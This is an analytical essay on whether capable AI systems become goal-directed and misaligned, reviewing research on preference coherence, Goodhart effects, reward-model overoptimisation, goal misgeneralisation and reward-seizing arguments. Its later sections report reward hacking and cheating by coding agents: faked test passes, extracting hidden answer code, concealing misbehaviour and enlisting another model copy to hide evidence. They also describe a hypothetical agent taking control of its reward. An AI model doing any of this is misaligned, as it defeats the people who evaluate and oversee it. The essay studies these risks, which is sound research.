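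Completeness rules out having no preference between two options, which is different from being indifferent. If an agent is indifferent between a new scanner and three extra nurses, adding £1 to the scanner should make the agent prefer it, but a hospital manager might well still be undecided. Now suppose an agent owns a scanner with a warranty, which it prefers to a scanner without one, but has no preference between either scanner and the nurses. A trader offers to swap its scanner for the nurses, then the nurses for a scanner without a warranty. If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with something worse than it had at the start.

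Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It gave up the scanner with the warranty, so it refuses the one without and keeps the nurses. The trader can't exploit it, yet its preferences remain incomplete and no utility function represents them. This rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history, and a defender of the argument could say that the agent now acts almost as if its preferences were complete, but that is a weaker claim than that they must become complete.

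Shah's objection applies to the last step. Even if advanced agents maximise expected utility, the twitching robot does too, so it doesn't follow that they will steer the world towards anything. Grace (2021) responds in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments can still describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Most systems that people build already have preferences partly about outcomes in the world, and the waste caused by inconsistent preferences prevents them from achieving those outcomes. Removing the inconsistencies would then make them pursue the outcomes more effectively.

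This seems plausible, but the strength of the pressure is an empirical question. A trader has to find a flaw and exploit it repeatedly before the system loses much, and a system can be inconsistent about things that nobody ever trades. The pressure Grace describes also doesn't determine which outcomes an agent pursues, so an agent could be perfectly consistent about repairing one program and then stopping.

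A simpler reason to expect more goal-directed systems is that developers want them. Customers pay for agents that finish long tasks, and companies now reward models for completing them. METR's time horizons suggest that this is working, since an agent is unlikely to finish a 16-hour task if it loses track of its goal. The break-in at Hugging Face is a case of sustained pursuit that no user had requested. If this explanation is right, goal-directedness comes from training on long tasks, and a larger text predictor is not necessarily more goal-directed than a smaller one.

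### Stated preferences in larger models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested directly whether preferences become more consistent with scale. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), they asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome x a mean utility μ and a spread σ:

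P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If the mean utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76 per cent of the time.

They found that utilities of this kind better explained the answers of larger and more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer. If a model chose at random in each of the three comparisons, a quarter of the results would be cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent were. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected-utility theory requires.

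These results are evidence that a language model's stated preferences are not just noise. They are weaker evidence about Completeness, because the questions force a choice. A model with no preference must still name an option, and the statistical model treats evenly split answers as indifference. Asking again with a small bonus added to one option would help to distinguish indifference from having no preference.

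In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell surveyed language models on cultural values and found that changing how they presented the questions altered the answers considerably. A model's answers on some values also did not reliably predict its answers on others. Their criticism applies to this kind of survey in general, and it is a reason to doubt that a utility function fitted to one questionnaire will hold outside it.

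The trend also has a less worrying explanation. People have written a great deal about which outcomes are better, and a larger model has learned this material more thoroughly. It may give consistent answers about outcomes for the same reason that it gives consistent answers about geography. To show that the utilities are goals in the causal sense, researchers would have to show that an agent acts on them, and that it switches to a different action when that becomes the way to get the preferred outcome.

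### Whether errors become more random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. An AI system that consistently pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. One that is a "hot mess" should fail differently each time, which would make its failures more like industrial accidents. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

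error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

If a question has four options and the first is correct, the correct answer can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always chooses the second option has the average answer (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 1² + 1² = 2, its variance is 0, and its incoherence is 0. A model that guesses uniformly has the average answer (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Its squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. The squared distance from each guess to the average is also 0.75, so the variance is 0.75 and the incoherence is 0.5.

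| Behaviour on the question | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses uniformly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Always reports a 25% probability for each option | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Their main results use a related measure based on probabilities, and they report similar trends with squared error. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were also more incoherent, though about as accurate, so the trend doesn't seem to arise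 only because hard questions take longer.

Longer reasoning may not be the cause of the incoherence, however, because a model that is confused by a problem may both write more and answer more randomly. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced it much more, because the random errors cancelled out. Agents often can't use this remedy, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

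Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. Among the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that takes small steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

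The third row of the table shows a problem with that conclusion. This model makes the same mistake every time it errs, yet its incoherence is 0.9. If it makes the mistake with probability p, its incoherence is 1 − p, which rises as the mistake becomes rarer. An agent that sabotaged one job in ten, always in the same way and for the same reason, would therefore count as a "hot mess". Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. But the problem can't explain all the results, because on easy questions the larger models made fewer errors and were also less incoherent.

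A low incoherence score is just as ambiguous. A model that is unsure and reports 25 per cent for each option every time scores 0, and so does a model that always gives the same wrong answer. This can happen in Hägele and colleagues' data because they let the leading commercial models report probabilities. Even a wrong answer that a model always repeats may reflect a misconception rather than a goal, since it is hard to see what goal a wrong answer to a chemistry question would serve.

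Random error can also fall sharply while its share of total error rises. If a developer reduces a system's total error from 10 to 1 and its variance from 5 to 0.8, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though variance has fallen by a factor of more than six. The study is therefore compatible with the growth in time horizons. It is also compatible with *Utility Engineering*, since a model may rank outcomes consistently and still carry out long tasks erratically. The commercial models tested in the study also date from the first half of 2025, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

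The evidence suggests that more capable agents are better at pursuing the goals people give them, and that larger models state more consistent preferences. None of these studies shows that scale by itself gives a system one lasting goal of its own. The useless key in the maze also shows that a model can respond to several things at once.

Hägele and colleagues also point out a limit to their reassurance. They divide bias into the gap between a system's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had correct answers and tests. Where designers specify the objective badly, more capability could shrink the variance and the first gap towards zero but leave the second unchanged. The system would then pursue the wrong objective consistently, and the heating controller, for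 example, would switch on the lamp under the thermometer every morning.

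## Misspecified objectives under stronger optimisation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them to steer the economy. The usual wording of *Goodhart's law*, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Designers of AI systems face the same problem when they give a system a proxy to maximise. Many proxies remain good measures even under a lot of optimisation, so the usual wording is too strong. The outcome depends mainly on what the proxy's errors look like.

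### When more optimisation still helps

Suppose a hospital has a language model write several drafts of a letter to patients. An automatic rater scores the drafts, and the hospital sends the one with the highest score. The hospital wants a letter that patients understand, so the score is a proxy:

score = true value + error

Suppose also that true value and error are independent, and that each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The rater is then a poor one, since its errors are as large as the real differences between drafts.

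| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the chosen draft | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the chosen draft's score is error, so the letter will always be worse than its score suggests. The letters still get better as the hospital considers more drafts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that selecting for a high score raises true value and error in proportion to their variances. If the rater's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 drafts would have a true value of about 2.9.

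The planner in the earlier example did worse with a longer search because all but one of its plans were worthless. Here the quality of the drafts varies as much as the errors in their scores, so a high score is still good evidence of a good letter.

### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution but more common under a *heavy-tailed* one, where the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns follow such a distribution, and so might the errors of a rater that is usually sensible but gives absurdly high scores to a few strange texts.

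Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such errors can remove the whole benefit of optimisation. To see how, suppose the hospital accepts only drafts above some minimum score. The last column below uses Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution.

| Minimum score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
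|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.10 |

At low cutoffs the two raters are about equally useful, so a hospital that tested only low cutoffs would see little reason to worry. At higher cutoffs the raters differ. A draft can score 30 because it is extraordinarily good or because the rater has made an enormous error. If the rater's errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error is far more likely, so the score is almost no evidence of the draft's quality, and the accepted drafts are about as good as random ones.

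The theorem assumes that true value and error are independent, and that true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Under these conditions, true value falls back to its average but no lower. The hospital wastes its effort, but its letters end up no worse than if it had picked each one at random.

Developers often try to limit such failures by penalising a policy for moving away from the model it started as. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

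KL = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the new policy's probability of producing the text x, and Q(x) is the original model's. Picking the best of 10 drafts gives a KL divergence of about 1.4. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a divergence close to zero. With the errors in the table, a text overrated by more than a million appears about once in 10^18 drafts. A policy that produced one every 100,000 drafts, and otherwise wrote as before, would raise its average score by at least 10 with a divergence of about 0.0003. The quality of the letters would not change, and the penalty would barely increase.

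Even light-tailed errors can make strong selection unsafe if they depend on a draft's true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the rater judges outstanding and terrible drafts exactly, but makes large, normally distributed errors about drafts with true values between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated mediocre drafts, so extreme selection can't push the average true value of the selected drafts above 1.

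They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a deliberate search for texts with extreme scores found none large enough to cause the catastrophic case. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small by current standards, and no search can cover all possible texts.

### Leaving out something people value

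A proxy can also measure some things perfectly accurately and omit others that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case, assuming that everything people value competes for limited resources. In its example, the designers of a recommender system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention. The designers ask the system to maximise only the first two because they find those easier to measure.

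Suppose that no quantity can fall below 0, and that the system starts with much more diversity and well-being than revenue and engagement.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy works very well at first, because the system was neglecting revenue and engagement. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers true value. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true value by nearly 2 points, and the system takes it anyway because the objective gives no weight to what is lost.

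In the model, optimising any incomplete proxy drives the omitted quantities to their minimum. If one were still above its minimum at the end, the system could convert the remainder into something the proxy counts. How bad this is depends on the minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens with diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

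The result also assumes that the system optimises completely and can trade every quantity for the others. A hospital parcel robot whose objective omits the colour of the curtains won't ruin them, because that wouldn't help it deliver parcels. But it might reduce staff access to the lift if its objective omits that too, because it can use the lift for deliveries.

Careful design alone can't prevent misspecification. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract between an employer and an employee. Contracts are always incomplete because foreseeing every case would be impossible or too expensive, so courts and customs fill the gaps. The paper advises AI researchers to expect similar gaps in objectives and to design for them.

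Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their model. One is to have the system leave the omitted quantities unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has a list of them. The other is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever people care about most at the time. These updates guarantee an improvement at each step if the system doesn't destroy resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their corrections.

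### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues measured how a learned proxy fails. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. They used two methods, picking the best of n answers and reinforcement learning, and fitted a curve to each:

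best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β describes how quickly that usefulness declines. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would be 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, peak at 1.00 for the best of about 150, and fall to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The real curves had the same shape. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

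Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain a falling curve, since true value always rises in that case. To explain the decline, Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with four kinds of Goodhart effect:

- *Regressional*: the proxy contains random error, so selection partly picks out the error, as in the first table above.
- *Extremal*: the proxy works in familiar cases but not in extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a few paragraphs, and a reward model may conclude that ten pages are better still.
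- *Causal*: the proxy goes along with value without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: the system actively manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart effects. They expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to produce them, and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that if reward models have light-tailed errors and still fail under strong optimisation, the errors probably depend on true value.

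Larger reward models and more ratings both kept the proxy reliable under more optimisation. Increasing the size of the optimised model did not make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold score as one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, though Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods don't avoid the problem.

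A second early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), found that larger networks could worsen the effects of a faulty reward. It tested nine faulty reward functions across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing a video game. It varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and also tried longer training, finer control and better sensors. More capable agents earned a lower true reward in five of the nine cases, and the fall was abrupt in four of those.

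In one case, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and the designers had replaced the objective "minimise the average journey time" with "maximise the average speed". Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose that 19 cars slow to 90 kilometres an hour to let one car join at 80, for an average of 89.5. If the joining car stops on the slip road instead, the others can drive at 100 and the average rises to 95, although the stopped car never finishes its journey.

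The fall is abrupt because stopping is a different strategy, and the smaller networks show no sign of it. Anyone extrapolating from their results would have predicted further improvement. An abrupt fall seems more dangerous than the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues, which at least give some warning.

But four of the nine proxies did not cause this problem. In the video game, designers rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and scored more points. In the COVID task, whether the larger network failed depends partly on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. The network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, and some public health officials would have preferred its policy. It received less true reward because they had included the political damage from acting before people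 could see an outbreak.

### Reward hacking in current models

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It has become common in coding agents, which developers reward for passing automated tests, though the reported rates vary greatly.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of OpenAI o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that this was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get around and may have drawn o3's attention to the possibility of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder. A model's rate of reward hacking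 therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

More capable models do not always hack their rewards more often. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hacking rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The two Claude models hacked less than GPT-4o, which did so in 0.9 per cent of cases, even though they completed more tasks.

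*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and doing what was intended, using 30 programming projects that ranged from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but even the strongest models passed a smaller share of the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised answers instead of a real compiler.

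The gap grew with project length. At the 90th percentile of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting agents search longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. We would expect this if agents use extra inference compute to find both better programs and better ways to pass the visible tests.

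Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. The memorised table is clearly an exploit, but a program can also pass simple tests and fail complicated ones because of an ordinary bug. Weaker programmers write more of these bugs, so part of the improvement in stronger models is probably just better programming.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied attempts to cheat rather than successful cheating. He gave recent coding models difficult problems in an environment from which he had removed the answers. Nearly every model still searched for an answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems, after honest efforts had stalled. These searches earned no reward because there was nothing to find. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in earlier training environments where answers were available. His explanation is plausible, but he did not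 have access to that training. He also chose the tasks for their difficulty, and some of what he counts as cheating could be an agent exploring an unfamiliar computer.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, reward hacking made a major capability measurement unusable. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. With METR's standard agent program, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

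| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

If METR discards the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, and the upper limit of the interval rises to more than five years of full-time work. If it counts them as successes, it has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

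None of the rules measures the model's ability correctly. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate that ability, since the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

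A time horizon is itself a proxy, and it worked well while models either solved the tasks or failed them. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a developer that notices such behaviour would probably notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

### The case for a limit on optimisation

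Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should set a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because networks, data and compute are finite.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want, because people can't write down all their preferences and do not have entirely consistent ones.
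3. Under strong optimisation, the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between what the objective measures and what the developers want. If it is light compared with the tail of the true goal, more optimisation keeps helping. As it becomes heavier, optimisation stops helping and can then do harm.
4. Developers can't work out this tail, since that would require a formula for the true goal, so they can't locate the breaking point in advance.
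5. A capable agent that has passed the breaking point has reasons to resist correction, so the mistake may be irreversible.

They conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the network so that it cannot optimise further. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists earlier proposals to limit optimisation, going back to 2016. These include quantilisers, which are agents that choose at random among fairly good actions.

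The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third rests on theorems for particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not resemble any of them. The fourth shows that developers don't know where the breaking point is, but Maier and colleagues also treat a harmful outcome as a plausible default. They reason that complex human preferences leave many ways for the discrepancy to grow. This suspicion is reasonable but not based on measurement. The little direct evidence, from the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, points to light tails. The fifth premise depends on arguments about self-preservation and control that need separate support.

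Even if all five premises hold, it is unclear where the limit should be. A safety margin is measured from the breaking point, and by the fourth premise nobody knows where that is, so a developer could only choose a limit that seems cautious. A cap on training would also not limit the search an agent does when it runs, so a modest network with a large inference budget might still optimise a faulty objective too strongly.

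Collecting fresh feedback is a partial alternative to limiting optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning would add βd ln k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same in every round. On this view, developers should limit how hard they optimise against any one version of the reward model, but could optimise further overall. Retraining helps only while raters can still tell good answers from bad ones. The argument for an overall limit is therefore strongest where mistakes are irreversible or nobody can judge the results.

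### Understanding an intention and acting on it

The main counterargument is that greater capability also provides the remedy. Proxies fail because they miss what people mean, which more capable models are better at working out. A developer could use such a model as the rater. In the letter example, halving the rater's errors added about as much true value as considering many times more drafts, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation. An agent that understands the purpose of a task can also infer what its instructions leave out. For example, a competent programming agent doesn't need to be told that users will combine the features of a database. The smaller gaps of the stronger models in SpecBench are consistent with this.

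This helps with what the UN panel's brief treats as errors of competence, but not with misalignment, because an agent may know what the user wants and still have learned to pursue something else.

Reinforcement learning with automatic tests can produce such an agent. Suppose that an agent can honestly solve 60 per cent of its training tasks and can fake a pass on the rest. A policy of honest work earns a reward on 60 per cent of tasks, and a policy of faking the remainder earns one on all of them. Training favours the second policy, however well the agent understands that the user wanted a working program. To reverse this, the developer has to catch enough of the fakes. If a pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0 and a detected fake loses c, faking pays whenever the probability of detection is below

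1 / (1 + c)

The developer has to catch half of the fakes if the penalty is 1, but only one in five if it is 4. A developer can use a more capable model to detect fakes, but a more capable agent may also be better at producing fakes that pass inspection.

Some recent evidence suggests that models can recognise a rule and still break it. Gui reports that some models realised they were inside a sealed-off test and kept trying to exploit it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed misbehaviour and, in one kind of incident at OpenAI, tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. Hiding something usually requires some idea of what the overseer would object to. These observations don't show how often this happens, and a model can also imitate concealment it has seen in text.

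The Claude models with a rate of zero show that a capable model can avoid cheating on at least one benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and highly capable model, does cheat. The difference probably comes from what the developers rewarded and how well they checked it. These choices may also affect the model's behaviour outside the task, because a model that learns to cheat in training may go on to tamper with its reward or misbehave in unrelated situations.

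## Learned goals that differ from the training objective

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when its reward measures exactly what the designers want. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. One example is the heating controller that warmed an empty house during the holidays despite a correct reward. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal, so it scores badly on the correct reward. This distinguishes the problem from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty reward.

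### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

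Success rates alone can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 test levels, while a program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5 per cent. The researchers think this small advantage may come entirely from avoiding obstacles. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

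Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function separately from its policy. The value function gave much higher scores to positions near the end of a level, with a peak when the agent was touching the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent had been rewarded for touching the coin, but its value function had learned to score the wall highest and its policy had learned to go right. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from its value function would have expected it to stop at the wall.

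The agent went for the coin much more reliably when 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. By Armstrong's figures, it would have lost less than 1 per cent of its reward in such training by always running right, so even a slight difference in reward can correct a goal. Varying the cheese's position in a maze game was less effective. The researchers first always put the cheese in the top right corner, then placed it at random within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

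In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers switched to levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The language model that picked up a useless key in a maze made a similar mistake. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies like these when the proxies are simpler than the real objective or provide more frequent feedback.

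### How a value function departs from the reward

Byrnes expects agents that plan to have the same problem as the CoinRun agent, which did not plan. *My AGI Threat Model* divides the problem into *outer alignment*, which requires the reward to capture what the designers want, and *inner alignment*, which requires the agent's value function to match the total future reward. The CoinRun agent had an inner alignment problem, whereas the agent that stopped its car on the slip road had an outer one, because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

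Byrnes thinks the value function is bound to differ somewhat from the reward because the two have different inputs. The reward function receives whatever engineers connect to it, such as a button or a camera. The value function evaluates concepts in the agent's world model, and the agent keeps adding new ones. The value function can therefore assign a value to things the reward function can't detect, including a plan to rewrite the reward function.

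One source of error is *ambiguous rewards*. If overseers caught every lie during training, the goals "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" would earn the same reward. The two goals would lead to different behaviour only when the agent could lie without being caught, so overseers would not see the difference.

A second source is *credit assignment*, the process by which the learning algorithm decides which events led to a reward. A common method is temporal-difference learning:

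V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward received in moving to it, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. Suppose a bell rings whenever the hospital lift arrives, just before the parcel robot makes a delivery that earns a reward of 1, and the episode then ends. If α is 0.5, the value of hearing the bell rises from 0 to 0.5 after one delivery and to 0.75 after two. This works as a prediction because the bell precedes a delivery, but a robot that plans to make the bell ring may call the lift when it has no parcel. Each pointless call lowers the bell's value again, so experience corrects the mistake, though it can't correct one that is fatal the first time.

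Changes in an agent's concepts can also alter what its goal means. Suppose engineers manage to give an agent the goal "do what I want" while it models a person as having one consistent set of wishes. If it later learns that people want contradictory things at different times, the goal no longer identifies a single outcome. Byrnes calls this an ontological crisis and worries that it could happen after years of good behaviour. In his example, an agent reads a philosophy book in its seventh year of service and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

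*Continued learning* makes these problems harder to test for. Byrnes assumes that an agent's value function will keep changing after deployment, because it must assign value to new sub-goals. An agent trying to invent a better microscope, for example, may discover that it first needs a smaller laser. The agent may also influence its own training, as people do when they leave their phones across the room to avoid temptation. This assumption fits today's language-model agents less well, because developers usually freeze the models' parameters between updates. But an agent can still adopt new sub-goals from what it reads during a task.

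Byrnes expects some misalignment of this kind by default, even when programmers are careful. He describes a system that nobody has built, and the CoinRun results support his claims about ambiguous rewards much better than the rest of his account. He also doubts that separating outer from inner alignment will help solve either problem. The remedies he finds most promising, such as locating human values inside the agent's world model, would address both at once.

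### The argument that an agent would seize its reward

Perfect inner alignment would produce an agent that maximises its reward. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would be catastrophic.

They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Either its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number that the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The argument that it would do so, and would then take control of the camera for good, has six premises:

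1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of finding out which hypothesis is true, and acts on them rationally.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis about the camera.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. If nobody can give a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. This includes gaining lasting control over its reward.
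6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, such as people who try to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Once the agent controls the camera, it could still use more energy and equipment to make that control slightly more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

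Whether testing the camera hypothesis is worthwhile depends largely on how far ahead the agent plans and how likely it thinks the hypothesis is. Suppose the agent normally receives a reward of 0.6 per step, gives the hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, and would lose one step's reward by testing it. If the hypothesis is true, the paper raises the agent's reward by 0.4 per step. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for every remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if the agent plans more than 150 steps ahead. If the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of one in a million, it must plan more than 1.5 million steps ahead for the test to be worthwhile.

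Cohen accepts that some agents would assign a very low probability to the camera hypothesis. For an agent that has only ever seen chess positions, the explanation that rewards come from winning is far shorter than one involving a computer that simulates the game and a memory cell that records the result. He expects this protection to disappear for agents that work in the real world, because they already need a model of cameras and computers. In practice, the premise about impossibility seems weaker to me than to him, since failing to prove something impossible is weak evidence that it can be done.

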